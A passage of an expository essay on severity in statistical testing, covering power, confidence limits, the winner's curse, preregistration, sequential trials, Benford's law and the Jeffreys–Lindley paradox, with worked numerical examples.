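The table holds the p-value fixed, so the observed average has to shrink as the sample grows, which is why large samples might seem to give weak evidence. If the average instead stays at 0.1, it is just significant with 400 people, and the claim that the course adds more than 0.08 points has a severity of 0.66. With 10,000 people, the same average is 2 standard errors above 0.08, and the severity rises to 0.98. The larger sample also sets a tighter upper limit, since the claim that the course adds more than 0.12 points has a severity of only 0.02.

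If a report says only that a result was significant, it supports a weaker conclusion when the sample is larger. Someone who hears only that a study of 10,000 people rejected the null hypothesis has to allow that the average may have been barely above 0.02, and so can infer little more than that the effect is positive.

The severity is accurate only if the standard error is accurate. If the 10,000 people came from the 100 classes described earlier, the true standard error would be 0.024 instead of 0.01, and the severity of the claim "more than 0.08" would drop from 0.98 to 0.79.

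### Severity and power

For a just-significant result, the severity of "mean > $m$" is one minus the power against $m$. The power against $m$ is the probability that the average exceeds the cut-off if the true mean is $m$. The severity is the probability that the average does not exceed the observed value if the true mean is $m$. When the observed value is at the cut-off, these two probabilities add up to 1. With 100 people, the power against a mean of 0.1 is 0.16, so a just-significant result gives "mean > 0.1" a severity of 0.84. A result further beyond the cut-off gives the same claim a higher severity, such as 0.93 for an average of 0.25.

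High power against $m$ therefore makes a just-significant result worse evidence that the mean is above $m$. Many people expect the opposite, perhaps because they see power as a general measure of a test's quality. *Fallacies of Rejection, Nouvelle Cuisine, and assorted New Monsters* traces the mistake to the assumption that a result which is evidence of some discrepancy must be even better evidence of a very large one. The fallacy of making mountains out of molehills takes two forms, because there are two ways to get high power.

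One way to make the test more sensitive is to enlarge the sample. Going from 100 people to 10,000 raises the power against a mean of 0.1 from 0.16 to practically 1. It also lowers the severity of the claim "mean > 0.1" after a just-significant result from 0.84 to practically 0.

The other is to keep the sample as it is and ask about a more distant alternative. With 100 people, the test has a power of 0.84 against a mean of 0.3 and 0.999 against a mean of 0.5. But the severity of "mean > 0.5" after a just-significant result is 0.001, because a course that added half a point would nearly always have produced an average well above 0.2. The researcher would therefore be wrong to conclude that the course probably adds half a point because her test rejected and was almost certain to do so if the course added that much.

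The mistake with distant alternatives is easy to make because researchers often plan studies to have high power against the effect they care about. In the comments on Mayo's *Power howlers return as criticisms of severity* (2022), Peter Chapman, who had worked on herbicide trials at the chemical company ICI, advises anyone testing for a discrepancy of 10 per cent or more to use a test with high power against 10 per cent. This is sound advice for planning a study, but a rejection would not show that the discrepancy is at least 10 per cent. Suppose the power against 10 per cent is 0.9 and the cut-off is 2 standard errors. The standard error is then about 3 per cent and the cut-off about 6 per cent. A just-significant result gives the claim "more than 10 per cent" a severity of 0.1, and the researcher would need to observe a discrepancy of about 15 per cent to raise the severity to 0.95.

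Another commenter on the post objected that a significant result is meaningless if the power is barely above the significance level. Mayo answered with a test of whether a mean exceeds 150, with a standard error of 1 and a cut-off of 152. The power against a mean of 150.5 is only 0.07, so a just-significant result gives "mean > 150.5" a severity of 1 − 0.07, or 0.93. The objector may have been thinking of a collection of studies. If the tests in it have little power against the effects that exist, false positives make up a larger share of rejections, as they did in the calculation with 1,000 studies. That share depends on how many of the null hypotheses are true, but calculating severity doesn't require that number.

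High power helps when the test does not reject. The researcher then wants to know how large an effect she can rule out, and the severity of the claim that the mean is at most $m$ is the probability of a larger result than hers if the mean is $m$:

$$\text{SEV}(\mu \le m) = P(T > z;\ \mu = m)$$

Suppose that 100 people improve by 0.15 points on average, which is not significant. If the course added 0.3 points, 93 per cent of such studies would give an average above 0.15, so the claim that it adds at most 0.3 points has a severity of 0.93. The claim that it adds at most 0.1 points has a severity of only 0.31. The power against $m$ is the lowest severity that the claim that the course adds at most $m$ points can have after a non-significant result. With 10,000 people the power against 0.05 is 0.999, so any non-significant result would be excellent evidence that the course adds no more than 0.05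 points.

This extends Neyman's requirement that a test have high power before anyone reads a failure to reject as support for the null hypothesis. Mayo and Spanos object that his requirement treats all non-significant results alike, even though an average well below zero is better evidence against a positive effect than one just below the cut-off.

### What to report

Mayo advises researchers to report the discrepancies that the data support well and also those that they support poorly. For the average of 0.25 from 100 people, a report might include these claims:

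| Claim | Severity |
|---|---|
| mean > 0 | 0.99 |
| mean > 0.05 | 0.98 |
| mean > 0.1 | 0.93 |
| mean > 0.2 | 0.69 |
| mean > 0.25 | 0.50 |
| mean > 0.35 | 0.16 |

The researcher could report good evidence that the course adds more than 0.05 points and poor evidence that it adds more than 0.25. If she gave only the lower figure, readers would not learn how poorly her evidence supports a larger claim. If she gave only the observed average, they might mistake it for the true effect. Mayo and Spanos consider knowing which claims lack support at least as important as knowing which have it, because the unsupported claims suggest what researchers should test next.

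After this result, the claim "mean > 0.2", in the middle of the table, has a severity of 0.69, and "mean ≤ 0.2" has 0.31. Neither claim has passed a severe test, so the researcher should say that the study doesn't settle whether the mean exceeds 0.2. Mayo and Spanos set no official dividing line between high and low severity and recommend trying a few benchmarks.

She can also choose a severity first and then find the claim that has it. For a severity of 0.95, she subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the observed average, which gives 0.086 here. The same arithmetic gives a one-sided confidence limit.

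### An application to Benford's law

In many collections of numbers, low first digits are more common than high ones. Under Benford's law, the share of numbers that begin with the digit $d$ is $\log_{10}(1 + 1/d)$, which is about 30 per cent for 1 and less than 5 per cent for 9. Investigators use departures from the law as a warning that someone may have manipulated financial data. Their data sets are often very large, and critics complain that the usual chi-square test has "excessive power" and rejects the law because of trivial departures. One critic, Alex Kossovsky, listed six data sets that in his view follow the law closely, although the chi-square test rejects the law for each of them.

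A popular alternative is to average the gaps between each digit's observed share and its expected share under Benford's law, then compare this average with fixed thresholds. The accounting researcher Mark Nigrini proposed the thresholds from experience and recommended the method because its formula does not include the number of records. *Severe Testing of Benford's Law* (Cerqueti and Lupi, 2022) shows that the number of records still matters, because chance produces an average gap even when the data follow the law, and this gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. Fixed thresholds are therefore too strict for small samples and too lenient for large ones.

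Cerqueti and Lupi subtract the gap that chance would produce and test whether the remainder, the excess gap, is greater than zero. This test rejects the law for the first digit in all six of Kossovsky's data sets, and for the first two digits in all but one. They then ask how large an excess gap each rejection supports. As a rough boundary for a departure that matters, they derive from Nigrini's thresholds an excess gap of 1 percentage point for the first digit and 0.12 points for the first two. Their estimates and test statistics imply the following limits:

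| Data set | Records | First digit: excess gap exceeds (severity 0.95) | First two digits: excess gap exceeds (severity 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times between earthquakes | 19,451 | 0.23 points | 0.02 points |
| Populations of US towns | 19,509 | 0.07 | law not rejected |
| A company's price list | 15,194 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Distances of stars | 48,111 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| A genetic measure | 91,223 | 0.07 | <0.01 |
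| Oklahoma state expenses | 967,152 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| *Boundary* | | *1.0* | *0.12* |

Only the first two digits of the Oklahoma expenses exceed the boundary with high severity. Cerqueti and Lupi conclude that Kossovsky is wrong about this data set but right about the other five. Nigrini's thresholds would have rated the Oklahoma data as marginally acceptable, which Cerqueti and Lupi call "totally misleading".

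For the first digit, they describe the discrepancies with high severity as well below the boundary in every case. That seems too generous for the star distances, where the limit is 0.93 points and the boundary is 1. The claim that the excess gap for the stars is greater than 1 point has a severity of about 0.26, so the claim that it is at most 1 point has a severity of about 0.74. The data don't settle which claim is right, and a slightly lower boundary would have changed the answer. The boundary rests on Nigrini's judgement, and the severity calculation cannot show whether he chose well. But the analysis does answer the complaint about excessive power, because it separates the Oklahoma expenses from rejections that reflect only small departures, even though all six data sets are large.

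### From a statistical effect to a theory

A severe test of the digits does not severely test whether there was fraud. Cerqueti and Lupi looked more closely at the Oklahoma data and found too many amounts beginning with round numbers such as 10, 15, 20 and 25. Someone who invents expenses might favour round numbers, but an honest office that pays fixed fees or grants might too. An investigator who suspects fraud would need evidence that honest payments probably wouldn't produce, such as missing invoices.

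The same two conditions apply to such substantive claims, although there may be no exact probability to calculate. Suppose that 10,000 trainees improve by 0.02 points on average, which is just significant. The statistical claim that the mean is above zero has a severity of 0.98. The substantive claim is that the course raises scores. If it doesn't, but familiarity with the test again adds 0.02 points, half of all studies would produce an average at least as high as the one observed, so the result hardly tests the substantive claim. An average of 0.1 would rule out familiarity as the whole explanation if the researcher knew that familiarity adds no more than 0.02 points. She would need another test to find that out, such as a comparison with a control group.

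Mayo and Spanos quote Meehl's description of a researcher who gets a result significant at the 0.001 level and takes it as support of about 0.999 for the theory that predicted it. This researcher misreads the p-value and also applies it to the theory instead of the statistical hypothesis. After reading Meehl, the philosopher Imre Lakatos wondered whether statistics in the social sciences mainly provided "a machinery for producing phony corroborations".

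Mayo and Spanos reply that Neyman and Pearson's tests do not justify inferring a theory from a rejection. The null hypothesis and the alternative together cover every possible value of the parameter, so a rejection supports only the statistical alternative. Tests of a model's assumptions have a similar limit. If a researcher rejects the assumption that her observations are independent and come from a single distribution, she may infer that something is wrong with the model, but not that the observations depend on one another in some particular way.

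A theory may also predict an effect of a certain size. As Colling and Szűcs point out, the data can then support the statistical alternative without supporting the theory. Suppose a theory of learning predicts that the course will add at least 0.3 points. The average of 0.25 from 100 people is significant and has the predicted sign, but the claim "mean > 0.3" has a severity of only 0.31. If a later study of 10,000 people found an average of 0.35, that claim would have a severity above 0.999. The theory's explanation of why the course works would still need separate tests, because a rival theory might predict an improvement of the same size.

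## Whether severity improves on confidence limits

If the claim "mean > $m$" has a severity of 0.95, then $m$ is a lower 95 per cent confidence limit. A limit calculated this way lies below the true mean in 95 per cent of studies, whatever the true mean is. Severity and confidence limits agree at every other level too, so a researcher who already reports confidence limits may wonder what severity would add.

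### The same numbers

Suppose the researcher had tested the null hypothesis that the mean is at most $m$, instead of at most 0. Her p-value would be the probability, if the mean is $m$, of an average at least as high as hers, and the severity of "mean > $m$" is the probability of a lower one. The two add up to 1, so

$$\text{SEV}(\mu > m) = 1 - p(m)$$

where $p(m)$ is the p-value for "mean at most $m$". For the average of 0.25 from 100 people, the severity of "more than 0.1" was 0.93, so the p-value for "at most 0.1" is 0.07. Cella and Martin (2023), in *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances*, derive the same result for one-sided tests of a single parameter in general. They also quote Mayo's own remark that a researcher could arrive at severity by "varying the null hypothesis".

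A lower confidence limit separates the null values that the test would reject from those it would not. For the average of 0.25, the lower 93 per cent limit is therefore 0.1, the lower 69 per cent limit is 0.2 and the lower 50 per cent limit is the average itself. A graph of severity against $m$ shows all such limits at once. Statisticians already called the full set a confidence distribution.

Critics conclude that severity adds no new numerical information. They are right in the simple Normal case, where every severity and every confidence limit can be calculated from the average and the standard error.

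### Mayo's reply

Mayo accepts the arithmetic but objects to how researchers use intervals. They typically choose one confidence level, report one interval, and treat every value inside it as plausible. But a value is inside the interval because the test would not reject it, which is not evidence for that value. For example, a one-sided interval of all values above 0 contains 0.1, 0.5 and 50.

Her best example uses the just-significant results from 25, 100 and 400 people. With a cut-off of 2 standard errors, the lower 97.5 per cent limit is 0 in all three studies, so their intervals are the same. But the severity of "mean > 0.1" differs a good deal from study to study.

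| n | Observed average | Lower 97.5% limit | Lower 84% limit | Two-sided 95% interval | Severity of "mean > 0.1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.84 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.50 |

This is a good objection to reporting only the one-sided 97.5 per cent interval. It is a weak objection to confidence limits in general, since the 84 per cent limits already distinguish the three results. Mayo uses these limits herself in the comments on Mayo (2022), *A statistically significant result indicates H’ (μ>μ’) when POW(μ’) is low*. For a null value of 150, she compares just-significant results from 10,000 and 100 observations, whose 84 per cent limits are 150.1 and 151 respectively.

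Two-sided intervals also separate the results, because their upper ends fall from 0.8 to 0.2. Mayo answers that a researcher who runs a one-sided test needs a reason to use an upper limit, and that severity provides one. But the researcher already has an obvious reason, because she wants to know how large the effect is and the upper limit shows which sizes the data count against.

A researcher who reports confidence limits at every level loses no information by leaving severity out, but severity adds a way of explaining the numbers. Textbooks usually justify a 93 per cent limit by saying that the method gives a correct limit in 93 per cent of studies. The severity explanation is about this study's result. If the course added 0.1 points or less, an average of 0.25 or higher would turn up at most 7 per cent of the time. Many people will find that easier to connect with evidence. Mayo's advice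 to report poorly supported claims alongside well-supported ones is also useful, and a researcher can follow it using either confidence limits or severity.

### Claims in both directions

The researcher uses severity to set a lower limit after a rejection and an upper limit after a non-significant result. Cella and Martin object that she does not account for having chosen the direction after seeing the data.

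Suppose that the true mean is 0.2, the cut-off with 100 people, and that she always reports the claim with a severity of 0.95. In 5 per cent of studies the average exceeds 0.364, so she rejects the null hypothesis and puts her lower limit above the true mean. In another 5 per cent the average falls below 0.036, so she doesn't reject it and puts her upper limit below the true mean. She therefore makes a false claim in 10 per cent of studies, although every claim she makes has a severity of 0.95.

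Cella and Martin's alternative comes from possibility theory, which gives each claim two numbers instead of one. The possibility of a claim measures how compatible it is with the data, and the support for a claim is 1 minus the possibility of its negation. The theory represents not knowing whether a claim is true by giving it full possibility and no support. Cella and Martin require that the probability of giving support of 0.95 or more to even one false claim is at most 5 per cent, however many claims the researcher examines and however she picks them.

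If they start from the researcher's one-sided test, support after a rejection is the same as severity. After a non-significant result, support for "mean at most $m$" is zero for every $m$, because the test's whole 5 per cent error rate is assigned to mistakes in the other direction. They admit that this isn't satisfactory. They prefer to start from the likelihood, which is the probability of the data as a function of the unknown mean. In the Normal case, the possibility of a single value is then its two-sided p-value, and the support for a one-sided claim is twice its severity minus 1, or zero if the severity is below 0.5.

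| Claim (average 0.25, n = 100) | Severity | Support |
|---|---|---|
| mean > 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| mean > 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| mean > 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| mean ≤ 0.2 | 0.31 | 0 |
| mean > 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |

Zero support for "mean > 0.25" seems a more natural description than a severity of 0.5, which a newcomer could easily mistake for moderate evidence. The method also handles claims with two ends, such as "between 0.1 and 0.3", which has support of 0.38. Subtracting the severity of "mean > 0.3" from that of "mean > 0.1" gives 0.62, but Cella and Martin point out that confidence distributions do not guarantee error rates for such claims.

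In the Normal case, though, the values with a possibility above 0.05 make up the ordinary two-sided 95 per cent confidence interval. So a researcher who wants to make claims in either direction can get the protection Cella and Martin ask for from this interval, which she probably already knows.

### Severity as the sample grows

The philosopher Glymour argues in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* that severity behaves badly in large samples. As the sample grows, power against a fixed discrepancy approaches 1 because the cut-off for $z$ stays at 2. Severity replaces that cut-off with the observed $z$, which moves as the sample grows. Glymour concludes that the severity of "mean > $m$" is uniformly distributed at every sample size, so it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If so, 5 per cent of claims would pass a benchmark of 0.95 whether the study had 100 people or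 a million, and the method would be consistent only if the benchmark rose towards 1 with the sample size.

His derivation treats the data as coming from a population whose mean is exactly $m$. In the training study, with a true mean of $\delta$, the severity is

$$\text{SEV}(\mu > m) = \Phi\big(Z + (\delta - m)\sqrt{n}\big)$$

where $Z$ is the sampling error in standard errors and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Normal variable falls below $x$. If $\delta$ equals $m$, the second term vanishes and the severity is uniform, as Glymour says. If $\delta$ is above $m$, the term grows without limit and the severity tends to 1. If $\delta$ is below $m$, the severity tends to 0. The table gives the median severity of three claims when the course really adds 0.1 points.

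| n | mean > 0.08 (true) | mean > 0.1 (false, but only just) | mean > 0.12 (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | >0.99 | 0.50 | <0.01 |

Severity therefore converges, except for a claim whose boundary is the true mean. Such a claim passes a benchmark of 0.95 in 5 per cent of studies, whatever their size. Every test with a fixed significance level has the same property, which is why 95 per cent confidence limits are right 95 per cent of the time. A researcher who wants this risk to shrink to zero has to raise her benchmark as the sample grows, much as Lehmann proposed lowering the significance level. She would gain little, because the mistakes that remain in a large sample are tiny. With a million people, a claim that overstates the mean by 0.002 points has a severity of 0.95 or more in about one study in 7,500.

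### The winner's curse

Glymour's distribution also covers every study, whether or not it rejects the null hypothesis. The researcher calculates the severity of "mean > $m$" only after a rejection, which matters when power is low. If the course adds 0.1 points, 16 per cent of studies with 100 people give a significant result. Their averages all exceed 0.2, so the false claim "mean > 0.1" has a severity of at least 0.84 in each of them.

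*Inflated Effect Sizes and Underpowered Tests* (Rochefort-Maranda, 2017) argues that severity misleads when a study has little power against the true effect. Such a study can reach significance only if the observed difference is larger than the true effect, so its significant results exaggerate the effect, a pattern known as the winner's curse. Severity rises with the observed difference, so it is inflated too, and makes large discrepancies look well supported when they aren't.

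The next table shows how strong the effect is in the training study, again with a true mean of 0.1.

| n | Studies with a significant result | Mean estimate among them | Share of them giving "mean > 0.1" a severity of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7% | 0.49 | 75% |
| 100 | 16% | 0.25 | 32% |
| 400 | 50% | 0.14 | 10% |
| 10,000 | >99% | 0.10 | 5% |

If a reader sees only the significant studies with 25 people, three quarters of them will strongly support a false claim. With 10,000 people, nearly every study is significant, so the problem disappears. Rochefort-Maranda concludes that good evidence for a discrepancy requires a powerful test, and he recommends minimum sample sizes and replication.

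Mayo's first answer, in *Do “underpowered” tests “exaggerate” population effects?* (2022), is that researchers should never use the observed average as the estimate of the true effect and should report a lower confidence limit instead. This is good advice, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the lower limits in the last column of the table are also too high if the reader sees only significant results.

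Her other answer does better. Severity depends on the whole procedure, including whether researchers withhold results that aren't significant. An audit has to check for this before anyone relies on the calculation. Without such selection, the false claim in the table reaches a severity of 0.95 in 5 per cent of all studies at each of the four sample sizes, as it should.

A commenter on Mayo's post asked how to calculate severity when significance acts as a filter. One way is to count only the studies that would have passed:

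$$\text{SEV}_{\text{filtered}}(\mu > m) = 1 - \frac{1 - \text{SEV}(\mu > m)}{\text{power against } m}$$

For an average of 0.25 from 100 people, the severity of "mean > 0.1" drops from 0.93 to 0.58, and even that of "mean > 0" drops from 0.99 to 0.73. With an average of 0.4, "mean > 0.1" would have a severity of 0.99. If 10,000 people improve by 0.1 points on average, the severity of "mean > 0.08" stays at 0.98, because practically every such study would have passed the filter. A result right on the cut-off gives every claim a filtered severity of zero, whatever the sample size, because every other study that passed would have had an average at least as high.

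Rochefort-Maranda is therefore right that low power weakens a significant result when readers see only significant results. But he is wrong to treat this as a fault in the severity of a study whose result readers would have seen whether or not it was significant.

His own example is of the second kind. He simulated two groups of ten observations with a standard deviation of 6 and a true difference in means of 0.01. The observed difference was 4.25, or 425 times the true difference, and the p-value was 0.036. The false claim that the true difference exceeds 0.1 had a severity of 0.961.

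In *Severity and Trustworthy Evidence*, Spanos (2022) replies that this was a "bad draw". He argues that the ten differences between the groups show a downward trend, which violates the assumption of a constant mean. He also reports that adding an eleventh pair of observations raises the p-value to 0.067, and that five other starting values for the random number generator give p-values between 0.13 and 0.84. The point about the trend is weak because Rochefort-Maranda generated the data from a model with constant means, so the assumption was true and the trend arose by chance.

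The other checks show that the result was unusual, which Rochefort-Maranda accepts. When he repeated the simulation 100,000 times, the p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so only about 5 per cent of the repetitions can have been significant. A severity of 0.961 or more for his false claim would occur in fewer than 4 per cent of the repetitions, which is the error rate one should expect from such a severity. As Mayo says, we can always imagine a true value outside a given confidence interval, and this is no objection to confidence intervals.

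Spanos also points out that the example gives little support for large effects. The severity is 0.92 for a difference above 1 and 0.5 for a difference above 4.25, so nobody using the full curve would infer a difference of 4.25.

### Undeclared tests and preregistration

A researcher can also select among several tests within one study. Suppose she tests three unrelated outcomes, each at the 0.05 level, and reports only the one that is significant. If the course affects none of them, the probability of at least one rejection is $1 - 0.95^3$, or 0.14. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, notes that the minimum severity of a rejection then falls from 0.95 to 0.86.

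Readers can make this correction only if they know about the other two tests. Some methodologists therefore recommend preregistration, in which researchers publish a dated plan of their hypotheses and analyses before they collect data. Rubin accepts that this helps readers judge severity in Mayo's sense if the researchers keep strictly to the plan, but he cites surveys from five fields in which, on average, about three quarters of preregistered studies departed from their plans.

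Researchers often have good reasons to depart from a planned analysis. For example, a researcher who planned a test that assumes equal variances in two groups may find that the variances differ and switch to a test without that assumption. Rubin argues that this still undermines the calculation of error probabilities, because they describe what would happen over many repetitions, and other samples might have prompted other changes. Nobody knows how many tests the full procedure contains, so its error rate is unknown too. Gelman and Hennig (2015), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, make a related complaint about researchers who rely on p-values and refuse to recognise that the theory behind them fails when the choice of analysis depended on the data.

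Rubin's conclusion that preregistration doesn't help in that case seems too strong. His formula for the error rate assumes independent tests, but two versions of a test on the same data nearly always agree. Switching between them might raise an error rate of 0.05 slightly, and in the worst case to 0.1. A researcher can estimate the increase by simulating the rule she used to switch. Readers can still see from the preregistered plan that she changed the test and didn't, for instance, swap one outcome for another.

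He is more convincing about Popper. Popper measured the severity of a test by how much more probable the evidence is given the hypothesis and background knowledge than given background knowledge alone. That ratio does not depend on how many tests a researcher ran in private, so knowing the researcher's plan would not change it. Popper relied on other scientists to criticise the hypothesis in public. Mayo thinks this leaves out something a reader needs to know, and a reader of the one significant outcome out of three would probably agree.

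### Trials that may stop early

Even when a procedure is fully declared, its severity can be undefined until someone decides how to rank the possible results. Clinical trials often have this problem because researchers examine the data as they come in and stop if the treatment is clearly working. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes McPherson's demonstration that repeatedly examining the data in this way increases the risk of a type I error.

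Suppose the researcher in the training study looks at her data after 100 people. If $z$ is above 2, she stops and rejects the null hypothesis. If not, she continues to 400 people and tests again with the same cut-off. If the course adds exactly zero points, she will reject in about 4.1 per cent of studies instead of 2.3.

Now suppose she stops at the first look with an average of 0.25. To find the severity of "mean > 0.1", she has to add up the probabilities of all the results that would have fitted the claim less well. When every possible result comes from a sample of the same size, a lower average is always a worse fit. Here she has to compare her result with ones from 400 people. An average of 0.13 from 400 people is only about half as large as hers, but its $z$ is 2.6 and hers is 2.5. The severity depends on which of the two she ranks higher:

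| How she ranks the results | Severity of "mean > 0.1" |
|---|---|
| By average | 0.93 |
| By distance above 0.1, in standard errors | 0.90 |
| By $z$, the distance above 0 in standard errors | 0.72 |

The last figure is so low because, if the true mean is 0.1, about 21 per cent of studies continue to the second look and finish with a $z$ above 2.5. The ranking by $z$ counts all of these as better fits than her result. That ranking seems the least suitable of the three, since the claim is about 0.1, not 0. The choice between the other two is less clear.

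Confidence limits, like severity, depend on how the possible results are ranked. Under the ranking by average, 0.1 is a lower 93 per cent limit, but under the ranking by $z$ it is only a lower 72 per cent limit. Statisticians have proposed several rankings for sequential trials without settling on one, so a researcher who reports either a limit or a severity should choose her ranking before the first look and name it in the report. Bayesian methods need no ranking, because they use only the probability of the observed data.

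## Bayesian and likelihood readings of the same rejection

A Bayesian statistician gives each hypothesis a prior probability before seeing the data and then updates it to a posterior probability. The data affect the update only through their probability under each hypothesis, so possible results that were not observed have no influence. With a large sample, a Bayesian analysis can favour a null hypothesis that a significance test rejects.

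### A significant result that favours the null hypothesis

Suppose a Bayesian colleague of the researcher in the training study thinks that the course may well have no effect at all. He gives the null hypothesis that $\mu$ is 0 a prior probability of one half and spreads the other half over all other values as a Normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The corresponding significance test is two-sided and rejects the null hypothesis if the sample average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which has a probability of 0.05 if $\mu$ is 0.

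If $\mu$ is 0, the sample average is Normal with variance $1/n$. Under the alternative, the colleague's uncertainty about $\mu$ adds a variance of 1, so the sample average is Normal with variance $1 + 1/n$. He divides the density of the observed average under the null hypothesis by its density under the alternative:

$$\text{BF}_{01} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\; e^{-n\bar{x}^2/2}}{\sqrt{n/(n+1)}\; e^{-n\bar{x}^2/2(n+1)}} = \sqrt{1+n}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{n}{n+1}\right)$$

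where $z = \bar{x}\sqrt{n}$. This ratio is the Bayes factor, and it tells him how much to multiply the odds on the null hypothesis. He started with even odds, so the posterior probability of the null hypothesis is $\text{BF}_{01}/(1+\text{BF}_{01})$. The table gives the results for averages exactly 1.96 standard errors above zero, all with a two-sided p-value of 0.05.

| n | Observed average | Bayes factor for the null | Posterior probability of the null |
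|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.196 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 4.6 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.0196 | 14.7 | 0.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00196 | 146 | 0.99 |

In every row, the test rejects the null hypothesis, but the colleague becomes more confident that it is true. This disagreement is called the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. The British scientist Harold Jeffreys discussed it in a 1939 textbook, and Lindley called it a paradox in 1957. Lindley showed that, for any prior weight on the null hypothesis, there is a sample size at which a result can be significant at the 5 per cent level while the null hypothesis has a posterior probability of 95 per cent. With the colleague's prior, that sample size is about 16,800 people.

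### The point mass and the spread

An average of 0.0196 from 10,000 people fits a mean of zero poorly, but it fits most of the means allowed by the alternative far worse. The average would be unsurprising if the true mean were between 0 and 0.04, but the colleague put only 1.6 per cent of the alternative's prior probability there. He put most of the rest on means such as 0.5 or −1, which the data rule out. The density of the observed average is therefore 5.8 under the null hypothesis and only 0.4 under the alternative.

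The posterior probability of the null hypothesis depends heavily on how wide the prior for the effect size is under the alternative. With 10,000 people, the probability is 0.60 when the prior standard deviation is 0.1, 0.94 when it is 1, and 0.99 when it is 10. A very wide prior strongly favours the null hypothesis, even if someone chooses it to be neutral about the size of the effect.

The paradox also depends on the point mass, the prior probability placed on a mean of exactly zero. If the colleague drops it and uses only the Normal prior with variance 1, the posterior probability that the mean is zero or less is 0.025, the same as the one-sided p-value.

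The two analyses agree about large effects and differ only on whether the effect is exactly zero or tiny. Even with the point mass, the colleague gives a mean above 0.05 a probability of less than one in 10,000, and the claim that the mean is at most 0.05 has a severity of 0.999.

A Bayes factor does not remove the large-sample problem either. With 100 people, the colleague's Bayes factor counts against the null hypothesis when the average is more than 0.22 from zero. That boundary falls to 0.03 with 10,000 people and 0.0037 with a million. It shrinks a little more slowly than the cut-off for significance, but an average of 0.02 from a million people would still be overwhelming evidence against a mean of zero. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, rightly says that neither a p-value nor a Bayes factor measures the size of an effect.

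### Which number is at fault

In 1987 James Berger and Thomas Sellke argued that the conflict shows p-values overstate the evidence against a point null hypothesis. They answered the complaint about the spread of the prior by choosing the alternative that most favours rejection. If the colleague puts all of the other half of his prior on the observed average, a result 1.96 standard errors from zero is $e^{1.96^2/2}$, or 6.8, times as probable under the alternative as under the null hypothesis. The posterior probability of the null hypothesis is then 0.13, well above 0.05. This lower limit is the same for every sample size.

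That alternative is an odd one to infer, because the claim that the mean is greater than the observed average has a severity of only 0.5. Mayo makes this point about a proposal by the statistician Valen Johnson, which uses a similar alternative. For a result just significant at a one-sided level of 0.005, his method gives the alternative a posterior probability of 0.97, because it assigns a prior probability of zero to every value of the mean except zero and the alternative.

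George Casella and Roger Berger replied to Berger and Sellke in the same year. They blamed the point mass, which they described as "biasing the prior in favor of H0 as much as possible". Researchers usually care about the direction of an effect, which a one-sided test addresses. *P values overstate the evidence against the null* (2016), a post on Mayo's blog, cites Casella and Berger's result that sensible priors can reconcile the p-value with the posterior probability in such a test. The post treats the disagreement between the two measures as a reason to doubt the posterior probability, not the p-value.

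The statistician Stephen Senn gave an example of how much depends on the point mass. Two scientists agree that a new drug has an even chance of helping, and they agree on how large the benefit might be. The first thinks that a drug that doesn't help might do harm, while the second thinks it would do nothing. A trial gives a one-sided p-value of 0.05. The first scientist then gives a probability of 1/20 to the hypothesis that the drug doesn't help, which matches the p-value, but the second gives it 19/20. If the second scientist spreads the possible benefits like the positive half of the first scientist's Normal prior, reaching 19/20 takes a trial of about 20,000 people with the training study's standard deviation.

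### Whether a point null deserves its weight

*New Significance Thresholds as a Function of Sample Size* (2024), an economics preprint, argues that anyone who tests a point null hypothesis is committed to giving it a high prior probability. Otherwise there would be no reason to single out one value, or to demand strong evidence before rejecting it. The preprint accepts that economists rarely believe their null hypotheses, and concludes that they shouldn't run this kind of test when they don't.

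A researcher can test a null hypothesis of zero without thinking that zero is especially probable. She may single out zero because it separates help from harm, and choose a strict significance level because a false claim would have serious consequences. Mayo treats a point null as only a reference value, and a two-sided test as two one-sided tests with the p-value doubled to allow for the choice of direction. Even Edwards, Lindman and Savage, who favoured Bayesian methods, thought that testing an exact null hypothesis was rarely appropriate unless that hypothesis deserved special initial credence. A lump of prior probability at zero seems reasonable for Bakan's coin spirit, which has no way of acting, but is much harder to justify for a training course.

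A better defence of the preprint is that the point null stands for a negligible effect. Suppose the colleague spreads the first half of his prior probability evenly over means between −0.05 and 0.05 and leaves the second half as before. After an average of 0.0196 from 10,000 people, the posterior probability that the mean lies in this range is about 0.999. The researcher can easily accept this, because rejecting a mean of exactly zero gave her no reason to think the effect was more than negligible.

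Jan Sprenger, a philosopher of science, argued in 2013 that neither the standard Bayesian analysis nor the standard significance test resolves the paradox. He preferred to judge a point null hypothesis by how well it would predict future data. If the course adds 0.02 points, the null hypothesis is false but still good enough for prediction, because predicting zero change for each new trainee gives an average squared error of 1.0004, compared with 1 for predicting the true mean.

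Spanos used an example from particle physics in his 2013 paper on the paradox. Among 527,135 collisions, 106,298 were of type A, and the null hypothesis was that the true share is exactly 20 per cent. The observed share was 20.17 per cent, about 3 standard errors too high. If the alternative spreads its prior evenly over all shares from 0 to 100 per cent, the Bayes factor favours the null hypothesis by 8 to 1. Yet the data are about 89 times as probable if the true share equals the observed one as they are under the null hypothesis, and any share between 20 and about 20.33 per cent fits the data better than 20 per cent does. A physicist learns more from the severity of claims about how far the share exceeds 20 per cent than from either verdict on exactly 20 per cent. The claim that the share is above 20.07 per cent has a severity of about 0.96, and the claim that it is above 20.2 per cent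 has a severity of only about 0.26.

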